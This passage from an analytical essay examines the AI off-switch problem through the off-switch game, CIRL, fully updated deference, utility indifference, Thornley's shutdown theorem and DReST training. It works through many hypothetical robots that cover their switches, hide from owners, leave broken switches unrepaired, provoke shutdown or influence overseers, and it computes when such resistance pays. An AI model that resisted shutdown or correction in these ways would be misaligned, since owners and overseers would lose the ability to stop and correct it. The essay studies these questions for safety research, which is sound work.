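Competing goals are also more likely to prevent drastic conduct than mild conduct. Thorstad mainly disputes the prediction that AI systems will seize enough power to disempower humanity, and almost any concern for people would weigh against doing that. He also says he hopes to be paid every month, which is a mild way of seeking resources. A robot with decent goals might never bolt a plate over its switch but still ask its owner to wait until the kettle has boiled before switching the robot off. The conclusion of the five-premise argument covers both kinds of conduct.

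### Adding safeguards to the objective

LeCun replied to Russell that designers would include such terms from the start. In the 2019 debate, he said one would have to be "unbelievably stupid" to give a very powerful machine an open-ended objective without them, and compared doing so to building a car without brakes. He also wanted a way to add terms when unforeseen behaviour appeared. The AI researcher Francesca Rossi agreed that it would be odd to build a coffee robot able to kill people without also giving it priorities, so that it understood that the coffee is not worth a life.

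Boudry suggests wording the robot's goal so that it applies "only while you are running", is subject to further instructions, and yields zero reward if the robot resists shutdown or reprogramming. The first condition alone changes little, because a robot scored on the number of days it keeps the house in order already earns nothing while it is off. It still gains 268.5 days from full protection.

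The penalty for resistance is more effective, but it depends on detection. Let d be the chance that the system scoring the robot recognises a precaution as resistance and sets the reward to zero. If we ignore any value placed on obedience, covering the switch is worth (1 − d) × (1 − c), and leaving it alone is worth 1 − p, where p is the chance of a press. With p at 0.1 and c at 0.02, the penalty deters the robot if d is above about 8 per cent. If p rises to 0.9, d has to be above about 90 per cent. If the press is certain, complying and detected resistance are both worth zero, so the robot loses nothing by resisting. A designer could fix this by making detected resistance worth much less than zero, but the scoring system would still have to recognise that a robot working upstairs with the door shut might be avoiding its owner.

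Russell replied to Rossi that people build machines with the wrong objectives all the time. He said the standard approach to AI assumes that the objective is fixed and known, and gave social media systems that maximise clicks as an example. LeCun answered that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had more recently stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion. Russell took this as proof of his point, since Facebook had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people.

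The example supports part of each man's case. It shows that a large company with capable engineers can choose a bad objective and use it for years, so LeCun can't assume that only stupid designers would make this mistake. It also shows that a company can replace a bad objective, as LeCun said. Bengio suggested that LeCun and Zador would accept a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell would not when humanity's survival was at stake. Russell's objection is weaker for a robot in one kitchen, where a failure might injure a pet.

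Even a simple instruction like "obey the owner" can go wrong in each of the three ways that Fourie lists, following earlier research on misspecified rewards. The designers might give obedience the wrong weight, such as 0.5 when stopping on command requires 0.98. They might measure something other than obedience, such as the absence of complaints, which the robot can achieve by staying out of earshot. Or they might apply the right measure too narrowly, so that the robot obeys its registered owner but ignores a babysitter who sees smoke.

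Thorstad thinks this kind of worry is weaker for systems that understand language. He told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give every living person tumours to speed up research. It refused, and said its goal would be to save lives without creating unnecessary harm. A robot with that understanding would be less likely to treat "fetch the coffee" as an order to fetch it regardless of the consequences.

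But the answer shows only that the model can recognise what people would want. It doesn't show how much weight that would carry in the model's plans. A robot with w at 0.5 could explain that its owner wants it to stop, and then cover the switch. Its designers would have to discover the error and change the weight. Facebook's engineers could change their system's objective without any resistance from the software. A household planner, however, might predict that the new weight would mean fewer finished chores, which would give it a reason to avoid the update as well as the switch.

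## Why a competent robot might let itself be switched off

A household planner would have less reason to avoid a correction if it thought the correction might be right. A robot that understands people well might readily take its owner's hand on the switch as a sign that the task has gone wrong, and P5 is false for a robot that does. Such a robot stops because of what it has learned from her movement, not because it values obedience for its own sake.

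The Astral Codex Ten blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a babysitting robot programmed to take the children to the park on Saturdays. One Saturday the park is on fire, and the mother barricades the door and screams at the robot not to go. A robot that only follows its program keeps trying to leave. But if the robot's goal is to do what the mother wants, and it has to work that out from her behaviour, it treats the barricade as evidence that she doesn't want it to go and stays at home.

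The example depends on the second robot's goal. A robot whose only final goal is to deliver coffee can also learn something when its owner reaches for the switch, such as that it has picked up the salt instead of the sugar. But its best response is usually to put down the salt and carry on, because it can't deliver coffee while it is off. The owner's disapproval gives the robot a reason to abandon the task only if the robot's goal is to give her what she wants.

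### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, turned this idea into a small mathematical model. Russell was one of the four researchers. A robot is considering a single action, whose value to the person it serves is U. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, but she can't write down all her wishes in advance, so the robot has only a set of probabilities for U. It aims to get her as much value as possible, and it has three options:

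- It can act at once, without giving her a chance to stop it. This is worth U.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. She then lets it go ahead, which is worth U, or switches it off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the person is rational in the narrow sense that she lets the robot go ahead whenever U is positive and switches it off whenever U is negative. Waiting then gives her U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, which is always the larger of the two. Acting gives her U in every case, and switching off gives her 0 in every case. Since waiting is at least as good as either alternative for each possible value of U, it is also at least as good on average:

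Expected value of (the larger of U and 0) ≥ the larger of (expected value of U) and 0

If the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative, waiting is strictly better than both alternatives, even if the robot is highly confident, though not certain, that its action is good.

For example, the robot is about to clear the owner's desk. There is a 0.8 chance that she wants it cleared, which would make clearing it worth +10, and a 0.2 chance that she needs the papers in their current order, which would make clearing it worth −20.

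- Acting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting for her decision is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The 4 points that waiting adds are the harm that the owner prevents, a loss of 20 with a chance of 0.2.

This result holds only if the owner's decision depends on what she wants. If the robot believed that she let it go ahead eight times in ten whatever was on the desk, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, less than the 4 from acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a press that doesn't depend on the owner's wishes to a lightning strike. The press in the earlier coffee calculation was of this kind, because p was the same whether or not the coffee was a good idea.

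A robot waits for its owner's decision only if it is uncertain about the goal and expects that decision to reduce the uncertainty. In a standard Markov decision process, an agent that can't learn anything more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average reward were the true one. A robot in that position would treat clearing the desk as worth 4 and clear it.

### Owners who make mistakes

Real owners press switches by accident, misunderstand what a robot is doing and change their minds. Suppose that the owner makes the wrong decision about the desk with chance e, whichever decision is right. Waiting is then worth

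0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.2 × e × (−20) = 8 − 12e

This is better than acting, at 4, only while e is below one third.

The threshold is the same if the robot has already picked up the first papers when the owner reaches for the switch. With e at 0.1, her reaching for it raises the chance that she wants the desk left alone from 20 to about 69 per cent. Carrying on would be worth about −10.8, so the robot does better to let her press the switch. With e at one third, the chance rises only to 33 per cent, and carrying on is worth exactly 0. If she makes mistakes more often than that, the robot should conclude that she is probably making one now.

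A robot that is certain the clearing is worth +10 learns nothing from her movement. Waiting is worth 10 × (1 − e), so waiting is worse than acting whenever e is above zero. A nearly certain robot is almost as hard to stop.

| Chance that she wants the desk cleared | Value of acting | What waiting adds if she never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 per cent | 4 | 4 | 33 per cent |
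| 95 per cent | 8.5 | 1 | 9.5 per cent |
| 99 per cent | 9.7 | 0.2 | 2 per cent |
| 99.9 per cent | 9.97 | 0.02 | 0.2 per cent |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 0 | 0 |

A robot is sometimes right to ignore its off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has good information about what it should do and the toddler cannot judge its driving, so it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch.

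A single error rate is also too simple, because people probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore set the chance that the person lets the robot go ahead at 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a higher β means the person is less reliable. With β at 10, the owner would stop a welcome clearing about 27 per cent of the time and allow an unwelcome one about 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would be worth about 5.4. With β at 20, the two error rates would rise to about 38 and 27 per cent, and waiting would be worth about 3.9, slightly less than the value of acting.

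If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues can write the advantage of waiting as a difference:

σ² × (how steeply her willingness to allow the action rises with U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot's best guess)

The subtracted amount is what the robot would expect to lose if her interventions were random. The benefit of letting her intervene outweighs this loss only if the robot is quite unsure of U and her decisions follow U closely.

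In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) removed the bell curve and the formula for human error. They showed that the best choice depends on five numbers: the chance that the action is good, its average value when it is good, its average value when it is bad, and how reliable the person is in each case. This lets us separate two kinds of mistake. If a is the chance that the owner stops a welcome clearing and b is the chance that she allows an unwelcome one, waiting is worth 8 − 8a − 4b.

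A robot that serves its owner's wishes has more reason to get around a nervous owner, who stops clearings she would welcome, than an inattentive one, who misses clearings she wouldn't. If the owner never stops a welcome clearing, waiting is at least as good as acting, however many unwelcome ones she misses. But if she stops half of the welcome ones, waiting is no better than acting, even if she catches every unwelcome one.

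### What it takes to keep a robot unsure

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested how the robot's uncertainty affects its usefulness in a version of the game where it receives a noisy signal of the person's preferences. The robot was most useful when it was as uncertain as the evidence justified. Exaggerating its uncertainty made it more willing to wait but reduced the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from. A robot that has learned nothing about its owner can't tell which chore to propose. An owner may well stop using a robot that still asks whether she wants coffee after making it every morning for a year.

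Asking also takes the owner's time, which the basic game leaves out. If an interruption takes away 1 point, waiting in the desk example is still worth 7, compared with 4 for acting. But a robot that is 99 per cent sure gains at most 0.2 points from waiting, which is less than the point lost by interrupting her, so it would act without asking.

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved a similar result for robots that learn preferences from examples. In their model, a person first tells the robot which options she prefers, such as a risotto with 7 units of butter over one with 5. The robot estimates her tastes, then decides whether to cook a new recipe, do nothing or let her choose. If her choices contain errors, the robot defers only if it is uncertain about her tastes. If communication takes effort, a robot that is certain of her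 tastes never defers, even if she makes no mistakes.

Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone comparisons. When it kept only its best estimate of the person's tastes, as an ordinary neural network would, it never deferred. Methods that tracked its remaining uncertainty allowed it to defer. They conclude that designers shouldn't build such robots on models that give no measure of uncertainty.

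In the simulation, every decision not to defer counts as disabling the off switch, which is too strong an assumption for a household robot. The robot could add the butter without asking and still leave its switch uncovered, so that the owner could stop it if she disliked the smell. The simulation is good evidence about when a robot would ask for permission. A robot that cooks without asking would gain from covering the switch only if it also expected the owner to press it at the wrong moment.

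### Faults in the robot's own goal

The proofs so far assume that the robot correctly understands what it is uncertain about. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, examines what happens when it doesn't. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the approach behind the off-switch game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward and learns what that reward is from her behaviour.

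In Carey's example, a robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with even odds, depending on the person's preferences. One robot in ten has a programming error that turns a minus sign into a plus, so it scores the risky action at 2 or 54. The faulty robot doesn't account for the error. Because both of its scores are above 1, it takes the risky action whatever the person tells it.

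Adding an off switch doesn't help. The faulty robot scores being off at 0 and carrying on at 2 or more, so it has no reason to obey an instruction to shut down. It also learns nothing from the person's objections. By its scores, the risky action is best whatever her preferences are, so it can only treat an objection as a random mistake. She loses 50 in 5 per cent of cases, which is an average loss of 2.5 across all cases. Her gains in the other cases can't offset this because they are at most 2 each.

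Carey then wires the shutdown command into the robot, so that it obeys without weighing the command. The person can now order the safe action and shut the robot down if it disobeys. She gets 1 from the nine robots in ten that work and 0 from the faulty one, for an average of 0.9. But if the faulty robot can take a route that gives her no chance to press the button, it does, and her expected result is negative again. A household robot with a hard-wired switch might similarly misbehave in the room farthest from its owner.

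An error in the robot's goal is a more serious problem than an error-prone owner. People want an off switch mainly for when something else has failed, and a wrong goal is one of the most likely failures. Carey argues that designers could rely on the off-switch theorems only if they had made the robot uncertain about everything that could matter, without bugs or misunderstandings. He adds that an error in the prior, the probabilities the robot starts with, would cause the same trouble. If the designers gave zero probability to the owner wanting her papers left alone, no number of presses of the switch would convince the robot that she did.

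*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) notes that researchers disagreed over whether this kind of disobedience was a feature or a bug. In its favour, Milli and colleagues proved, as Carey reports, that a robot with correct beliefs about a person's preferences never lowers her expected reward by departing from her instructions. The car that ignores the toddler is an example. Carey's own example is compatible with the theorem because his robot has incorrect beliefs. But an owner may be unable to tell from a robot's behaviour which kind she has, because a car that is right to ignore its passenger and a car with a sign error both keep driving.

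### When the robot knows things the owner doesn't

Even without faults or human error, a robot may have good reason not to wait. In the original game, the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues, again including Russell, removed this assumption in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). They kept the person perfectly rational and gave both players the same goal.

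In the paper's main example, an assistant helps a user delete files. Only the user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Running legacy code | Running modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
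| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her decision, she should refuse on version 1.0, where running the code yields −1 on average, and agree on version 2.0, where it yields +2. The expected result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. They do better if the assistant runs legacy code at once and waits only when the code is modern. She still refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, but the expected result rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. This is the best they can do, so the ideal assistant sometimes acts without waiting for a decision, even when the person is perfectly rational.

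This works because she can infer from the assistant's decision to wait and ask that the code is modern. A cleaning robot could do the same if it knew which liquid was in its bottle and its owner knew what the worktop was made of. It might wipe at once if the liquid was mild soap and ask only if it was acid.

If the person has all the information the assistant has, the assistant can always defer to her without any loss. If the assistant has all the information she has, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues show that deference can decrease as the person learns more. In a variant with three system versions, when the person could see only the first digit of her version number, the best assistant waited for her decision on both types of code. When she could see the full number, the best assistant waited for one type and ran the other without asking, and the expected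 result rose from 1 to 1.33.

If either the person or the assistant can tell the other everything it has observed, the problem is solved, because the other can then decide with full information. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which letting the assistant send one more message made it defer less. They also found that when the person doesn't consider what the assistant's request implies, giving her more information can make the result worse, so the assistant could have an incentive to keep her less informed.

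A household robot will know many things its owner doesn't, such as what is at the back of the fridge and which plug feels hot. It can tell her the important part before it asks, which often makes it worthwhile again to wait for her decision. But Garber and colleagues assume a single decision and a robot that wants exactly what its owner wants. An owner who can't be sure that her robot shares her goals might reasonably prefer one that waits more often than is optimal in their model.

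### Fully updated deference

In the basic game, the robot can learn about the person's wishes only from her decision at the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation. A robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, find out what it needs to know and then decide for itself.

A household robot has many such sources. It can hear conversations, read the family calendar and see which papers the owner picks up in the morning. Suppose she errs one time in ten. Waiting for her decision about the desk is then worth 8 − 12 × 0.1 = 6.8. If the robot could cover its switch, watch her for a week and then err only one time in 20, deciding alone would be worth 8 − 12 × 0.05 = 7.4. It would do better to cover the switch unless the cover and the delay reduced that value by more than 0.6.

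Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the general problem "fully updated deference". A robot defers because it still has something to learn from people. Once it has learned all it can about what they want, the switch gives it no new information, so it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee reaching that point, it also has a reason to avoid being switched off now, so that it can act on its knowledge later.

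Astral Codex Ten explains the objection with an AI that has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer lunges for the off switch, which rules out blue. If the AI guesses between the other two theories, it will be right half the time. If it lets itself be switched off, people will pursue what they really want, which is better by the AI's own standard as long as they achieve more than half of what it could. With a million theories left instead of two, people would need to achieve very little for this to hold. But the AI can do better still by refusing to be switched off, gathering evidence until it knows the right theory, and then acting on it.

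The example is alarming because people don't want the world filled with office supplies of any colour, and none of the AI's three theories allows for this. A milder household version would be a robot whose designers assumed that every owner wants clear surfaces and left open only the order in which to clear them. When the owner reaches for the switch, the robot infers that it should have started with the kitchen table. After a month it knows her preferred order exactly, and from then on it can interpret her pressing the switch only as a mistake.

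In a reply quoted by Astral Codex Ten, Russell says a properly designed machine would never get into this state. It would start from a weak prior, one that rules out very little, and narrow its beliefs gradually. While it had any uncertainty, it would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. He thinks the paperclip example requires a machine that is completely certain of something false, which could happen only if its designers had given every other possibility zero probability.

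Russell also applies the off-switch theorem to a machine's plan to refuse shutdown and keep watching. Watching is an action, so if the machine isn't certain that people would allow it, for example because the machine is blocking the train tracks, it should ask first. If watching is guaranteed to be harmless, he sees no problem. If the machine ends up with a goal close enough to the true one to give people 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they are probably still much better off than they would be on their own.

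Yudkowsky answers that a machine stops gathering evidence before it is certain, once more evidence isn't worth the effort of collecting. It then acts on the average of its remaining beliefs. He thinks any learning rule people currently know how to write would leave that average far from what people value. Even a perfect rule wouldn't produce a machine that people could switch off, though they wouldn't need to.

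Astral Codex Ten suggests that Yudkowsky and Russell disagree about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model of human wishes that no evidence would correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if it could, and Russell's works if it couldn't. This seems right, and it means that the quality of the robot's prior matters more than how uncertain the robot is. Russell's 99.9 per cent doesn't settle the question, because he measures closeness by how much value people receive. An engineer who knew only that 999 of a thousand of the robot's beliefs were correct wouldn't know whether the wrong one concerned the colour of the napkins or the owner's nut allergy.

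Russell's case is somewhat stronger in a household, because the owner's wishes keep changing. The robot may know her filing habits perfectly and still fail to predict that she will have a migraine tonight and want silence. If there is a 5 per cent chance on any evening that she has a new reason to stop it, the robot in the desk example should defer to her as long as she errs less than 9.5 per cent of the time. So for a standing task, the robot may always be able to learn something from her use of the switch. But this works only if the robot's beliefs allow for reasons it hasn't seen before.

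Engineers would also need a way to build such beliefs into a robot. Astral Codex Ten objects that nobody knows how to give a modern trained network this kind of uncertainty about its goal. Russell replied that this is true only of systems based on deep learning, and that others, such as the game-playing program AlphaZero, include an old-fashioned search procedure that people can program. The planners in the household robots of late 2025 were language models, so the objection still applies to them.

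### More competence, more deference or less

As a robot gets better at its job, it usually reads its owner better and becomes more certain of what she wants. The first change gives it more reason to defer to her, and the second gives it less. Suppose that in its first month the robot is 80 per cent sure about the desk and its owner misjudges one in ten of its proposals. Waiting for her decision is then worth 2.8 more than acting. After a year the robot is 99 per cent sure, and it explains its plans more clearly, so she misjudges only one in twenty. Waiting is now worth about 0.3 less than acting, so the robot has less reason to accept supervision even though it has become easier to supervise.

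If its explanations had brought her error rate down to 1 per cent, waiting would still be better, but only by about 0.1, and the bother of asking her would outweigh that. The desk is an easy case, though, and a skilled robot can also recognise hard ones. On most days it might clear the desk without asking, but wait when it finds a stack of half-completed tax forms, because it knows its usual confidence doesn't apply to them.

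Reading the owner well can also make switching off seem unnecessary. In the off-switch game, being off only stops the robot from carrying out one action, but in a house it also means that nobody cooks dinner. A robot that understands people poorly knows only that something is wrong, so being off may be its safest choice. One that understands them better sees that the owner is looking at the papers in its hand. It can put them down, apologise and go to the kitchen, and it may then expect her to be better off if it keeps running. But if she wanted it off for another reason, such as the noise, it has corrected the wrong mistake and has less reason than before to let her reach the switch.

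## Whether a robot can be competent and indifferent to being switched off

A robot that defers to its owner because it is unsure what she wants may stop deferring once it knows her well. Some researchers have therefore tried to describe a robot that is indifferent to being switched off, however much it knows. If such a robot could also run a household well, competence alone would not imply self-preservation.

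### Paying the robot for being switched off

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out the problem in *Corrigibility* (2015). Thorstad lists four things they wanted from an agent. It should tolerate or assist its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and should not manipulate or deceive them. It should tend to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, and it should preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it develops.

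*Shutdown-Seeking AI*, by Goldstein and Robinson, describes a design that gives the agent two utility functions. The agent follows its ordinary goals until someone presses the button, and from then on it values being shut down. It has a reason to prevent the press if it expects more value from its ordinary goals, and a reason to talk people into pressing if it expects more from shutdown. A method called utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown to match what the agent would expect from carrying on, so that, before any press, it expects the same value either way.

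Full credit for the coffee, the reward considered earlier, is the right amount only if the robot is certain to deliver the coffee. Suppose the robot spills one cup in ten, so carrying on is worth 0.9, and there is a 50% chance that the owner will press the switch.

- With a payment of 0.9, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.9. Covering it is worth 0.9 minus whatever the robot loses by fitting the cover, so the cover is never worth fitting.
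- With a payment of 0.8, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.85. The robot gains from a cover if fitting it loses less than 0.05 of a coffee.
- With a payment of 1, leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95, while a certain press is worth 1. The robot now gains from provoking its owner, perhaps by running the blender during her phone calls.

The reward for being switched off also has to change from minute to minute. It should rise once the robot has filled the cup without spilling and fall if the milk turns out to be sour. Goldstein and Robinson think training a system to keep such a precise balance would be considerably harder than training one that simply seeks shutdown.

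Even with the exact payment, the robot has no reason to keep its switch working. Suppose a wire in the switch comes loose and mending it would take time worth 0.01 of a coffee. With the switch broken, the robot expects 0.9, because nobody can stop it. With the switch mended, it expects the same 0.9 from coffee and the payment combined, minus the 0.01 lost on the repair. So it leaves the wire loose, and if telling the owner takes any time, it doesn't tell her. This robot tolerates being turned off but doesn't repair its safety measures, so it meets only part of what Soares and colleagues wanted.

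Utility indifference can also make the robot worse at its job. Suppose a plan is worth V if nobody presses the switch, and the robot gets a compensating reward of V if somebody does. If the chance of a press is p, the plan is worth (1 − p) × V + p × V = V. Because this value doesn't depend on p, the robot doesn't resist being switched off, but it also plans as if no one would ever switch it off. For example, suppose a loaf started at nine would be slightly fresher than one started at six, and the owner always presses the switch at ten. The robot starts the loaf at nine and gets its compensating reward at ten, when the owner is left with raw dough.

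### Thornley's theorem and Thorstad's reply

Elliott Thornley's 2024 theorem about shutdown buttons, mentioned earlier, shows why designers want the balance to be exact. In Thorstad's restatement, it makes six assumptions about the agent:

- The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what other options it has.
- Its preferences are transitive. If it likes coffee at least as much as tea, and tea at least as much as water, it likes coffee at least as much as water.
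- It likes a higher chance of the outcome that it prefers.
- If it is indifferent between two outcomes, moving probability from one to the other makes no difference to it.
- It plans by predicting what it would choose at the next step, and judges its present actions by those predictions.
- It is indifferent to tampering as such. Two histories that differ only in what it did to the button are equally good.

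Suppose the chance that an agent's shutdown button is pressed is 10 per cent if the agent leaves the button alone, 4 per cent if it tries to prevent a press, and 90 per cent if it tries to press the button itself. The agent will reliably try to prevent a press if it prefers what it expects with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press. People can rely on the agent to leave the button alone only if it has no preference either way.

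Thorstad accepts the first five assumptions for the sake of argument, though he notes that some philosophers reject several of them. He replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to shut down. The agent may want something different after the order, just as his dog, once told to drop something foul it has found, prefers to drop it.

A request can change the agent's choice by giving it new information. Suppose the coffee robot also cares about the cat, and counts a scalded cat as a loss of 20 coffees. Before anyone speaks, it puts the chance of scalding the cat at one in a thousand, so carrying on is worth 0.999 − 0.02, or about 0.98. When its owner shouts at it to stop, it raises its estimate to one in ten. Carrying on is now worth 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, less than the 0 it expects from being off. All six assumptions still hold, but the theorem now predicts that the robot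 will help its owner switch it off. As with deference from uncertainty, this works only if the robot's goal includes what its owner is worried about.

The request also becomes part of the history. The sixth assumption is therefore false for an agent that cares about people's wishes, because that agent will not be indifferent between obeying an order and defying it, even if everything afterwards is the same.

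Thornley defends the assumption by doubting that training could reliably make it false. He argues that it would be hard to create agents that always do what people want, or to give them a strong and general enough dislike of tampering. A household robot could tamper with its switch in many ways, and training it not to cover the switch might not stop it from working behind a closed door. Thorstad replies that his dog doesn't always do what he wants, but "he will not eat me." He sees a large gap between imperfect obedience and causing a catastrophe after an emphatic warning.

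That answer is persuasive about catastrophes, Thorstad's subject, but less so about a robot that finishes washing a pan before it lets its owner reach the switch. Ordinary imperfect obedience is enough to produce that behavior. The answer also doesn't address what the robot might do before the order, such as avoid hearing it. A designer who wanted to prevent this milder resistance too would still benefit from an agent with no preference about the button.

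### Preferences only between runs of equal length

Utility indifference makes the values of being on and off exactly equal, so even a slightly better biscuit with the coffee would make the robot prefer one to the other. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes an agent whose lack of preference isn't affected by such small improvements. It has preferences between many pairs of outcomes in which it is shut down at the same time, but none between outcomes in which it is shut down at different times. For example, it prefers making two coffees before shutdown in an hour to making only one. But it has no preference between making one coffee before shutdown in an hour and making three before shutdown in two hours, and adding a biscuit to either outcome doesn't change that.

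Thornley defines preference by behaviour. An agent prefers one option if it always chooses it, and lacks a preference if it chooses at random. He argues that this doesn't imply the robot would choose at random whether to resist its owner, because a competent agent in the real world never chooses between options that guarantee how long it has before shutdown. Whether it resists or complies, it should assign some probability to being shut down soon and some to lasting longer, so both actions lead to the same possible lengths of time, but with different probabilities.

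He illustrates how such an agent would choose between mixtures with an ice cream shop that picks the customer's flavour by spinning a wheel. A customer with no preference among the flavours wouldn't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. In the same way, an agent with no preference among lengths wouldn't give anything up to make one length more likely. He calls this property neutrality and proves that it follows from his conditions. His main example uses paperclips, but the same numbers work for cups of coffee.

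| Choice | Total if shut down after the first hour | Total if shut down after the second hour | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90 per cent chance) | 3 (10 per cent chance) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10 per cent chance) | 2 (90 per cent chance) | 1.8 |

A robot that maximises coffee resists shutdown, because resisting yields more coffee (1.8 versus 1.2). A neutral robot compares the choices separately for each run length. Allowing shutdown is better whether the run lasts one hour or two, so the neutral robot always allows it.

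In the earlier break-even calculation, an ordinary robot covered its switch whenever the loss from fitting the cover was smaller than the chance of a press. A neutral robot leaves the switch uncovered if fitting the cover causes any loss at all, even if a press is almost certain. Thornley argues that resisting nearly always takes time or energy that the agent could have used for its goals.

One exception is accidental resistance. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a factory on top of its shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. A household robot might stack laundry baskets in front of its own wall switch because it was convenient. Thornley proposes providing several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by chance. But a neutral robot, like one with utility indifference, wouldn't maintain its own switch. If it noticed the baskets were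 in the way, it wouldn't spend time moving them, because that would mean giving something up to make an earlier shutdown more likely.

### Training agents with DReST

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) trained simple agents in this way with a reward called DReST (Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories). An agent plays the same small game many times, and the reward for a given length shrinks the more often the agent chooses that length. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate between lengths. Its best policy is to choose a length at random and then do as well as it can in the time available.

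The reward for a coin is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × (value of the coin ÷ m)

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1, i is the number of the current round, k is the number of possible lengths, a is how many times the agent has already chosen its present length, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has chosen the long run in six of the first eight rounds. In the ninth round, (i − 1)/k is 4. Another long run multiplies its reward by 0.9², or 0.81, while a short run multiplies it by 0.9⁻², or about 1.23.

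Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the behaviour carries over to new situations. Their agents moved around grids of up to five by five cells, collecting coins of different values before a fixed shutdown time. Each grid had a button that delayed shutdown. In one example, the agent can reach a coin worth 2 in its two steps, or press the button to get a third step and reach a coin worth 4. The researchers trained agents on 976 grids, many of them rotated or shifted versions of the same designs, and tested them on 200 grids with designs that were not used in training.

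They used two measures. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same one and 1 if it splits its choices evenly between two. An agent that chose one length 90 per cent of the time would score about 0.47. Usefulness is the average share of coin value the agent collects, out of what it could have collected in the length it chose. The comparison agents were trained with an ordinary reward, the value of each coin they collected.

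Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written descriptions of such grids with five possible plans. PPO and A2C in the table are the learning algorithms they used to train the grid agents.

| Agent | Reward in training | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ordinary | 0.67 | 0 |
| PPO | DReST | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| A2C | Ordinary | 0.64 | 0 |
| A2C | DReST | 0.74 | 0.77 |
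| Language model | Ordinary | 1.00 | 0 |
| Language model | DReST | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Cullen and colleagues were surprised that the DReST grid agents scored higher on Usefulness. Agents with the ordinary reward had done better on the training grids, so the researchers suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from learning those grids too closely. The DReST language model chose the best long plan 436 times in 1,000 and the best short plan the other 564 times.

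Neither measure shows whether an agent would avoid influencing its overseer. In 100 further prompts, the language model could get a higher expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model with ordinary training chose to do this 91 per cent of the time, and the DReST model 47 per cent. That is a large drop, but 47 per cent is close to chance, so the DReST model may only have learned to choose at random.

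A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* gives better evidence, from a test of two larger language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models could make a longer run more likely, which raised their expected score but lowered their score at every run length. DReST training reduced the average probability of choosing this from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. Random choice would have moved both towards 50 per cent. But Llama also became less likely to influence shutdown when doing so would have improved its score at every length, which neutrality doesn't require. A 30 per cent rate is also well short of the "never" in Thornley's proof, and the test measured written choices rather than a robot's actions in a home.

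### What neutrality loses

Usefulness considers only the coins available in a run of the length the agent chose, so it doesn't measure what the agent loses by choosing a short run. Suppose a short run earns 1 coin and a long run earns 3. A neutral agent, which splits its choices evenly, averages (1 + 3)/2 = 2 coins, while an agent that maximises coins always takes the long run and gets 3. If the long run earns 100 coins, the averages are 50.5 and 100. Both agents score a perfect 1 for Usefulness in each case. Thorstad objects that the number of coins lost has no upper limit, because the neutral agent keeps splitting its choices evenly however valuable the long run becomes.

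The agent still gets at least half of what the maximiser gets when there are two possible run lengths, but it can do worse when there are more. Suppose a robot could run for one, two, three, four or five hours, and only the five-hour run was long enough to finish the bread. If it chose each length with equal probability, it would produce a loaf one night in five on average.

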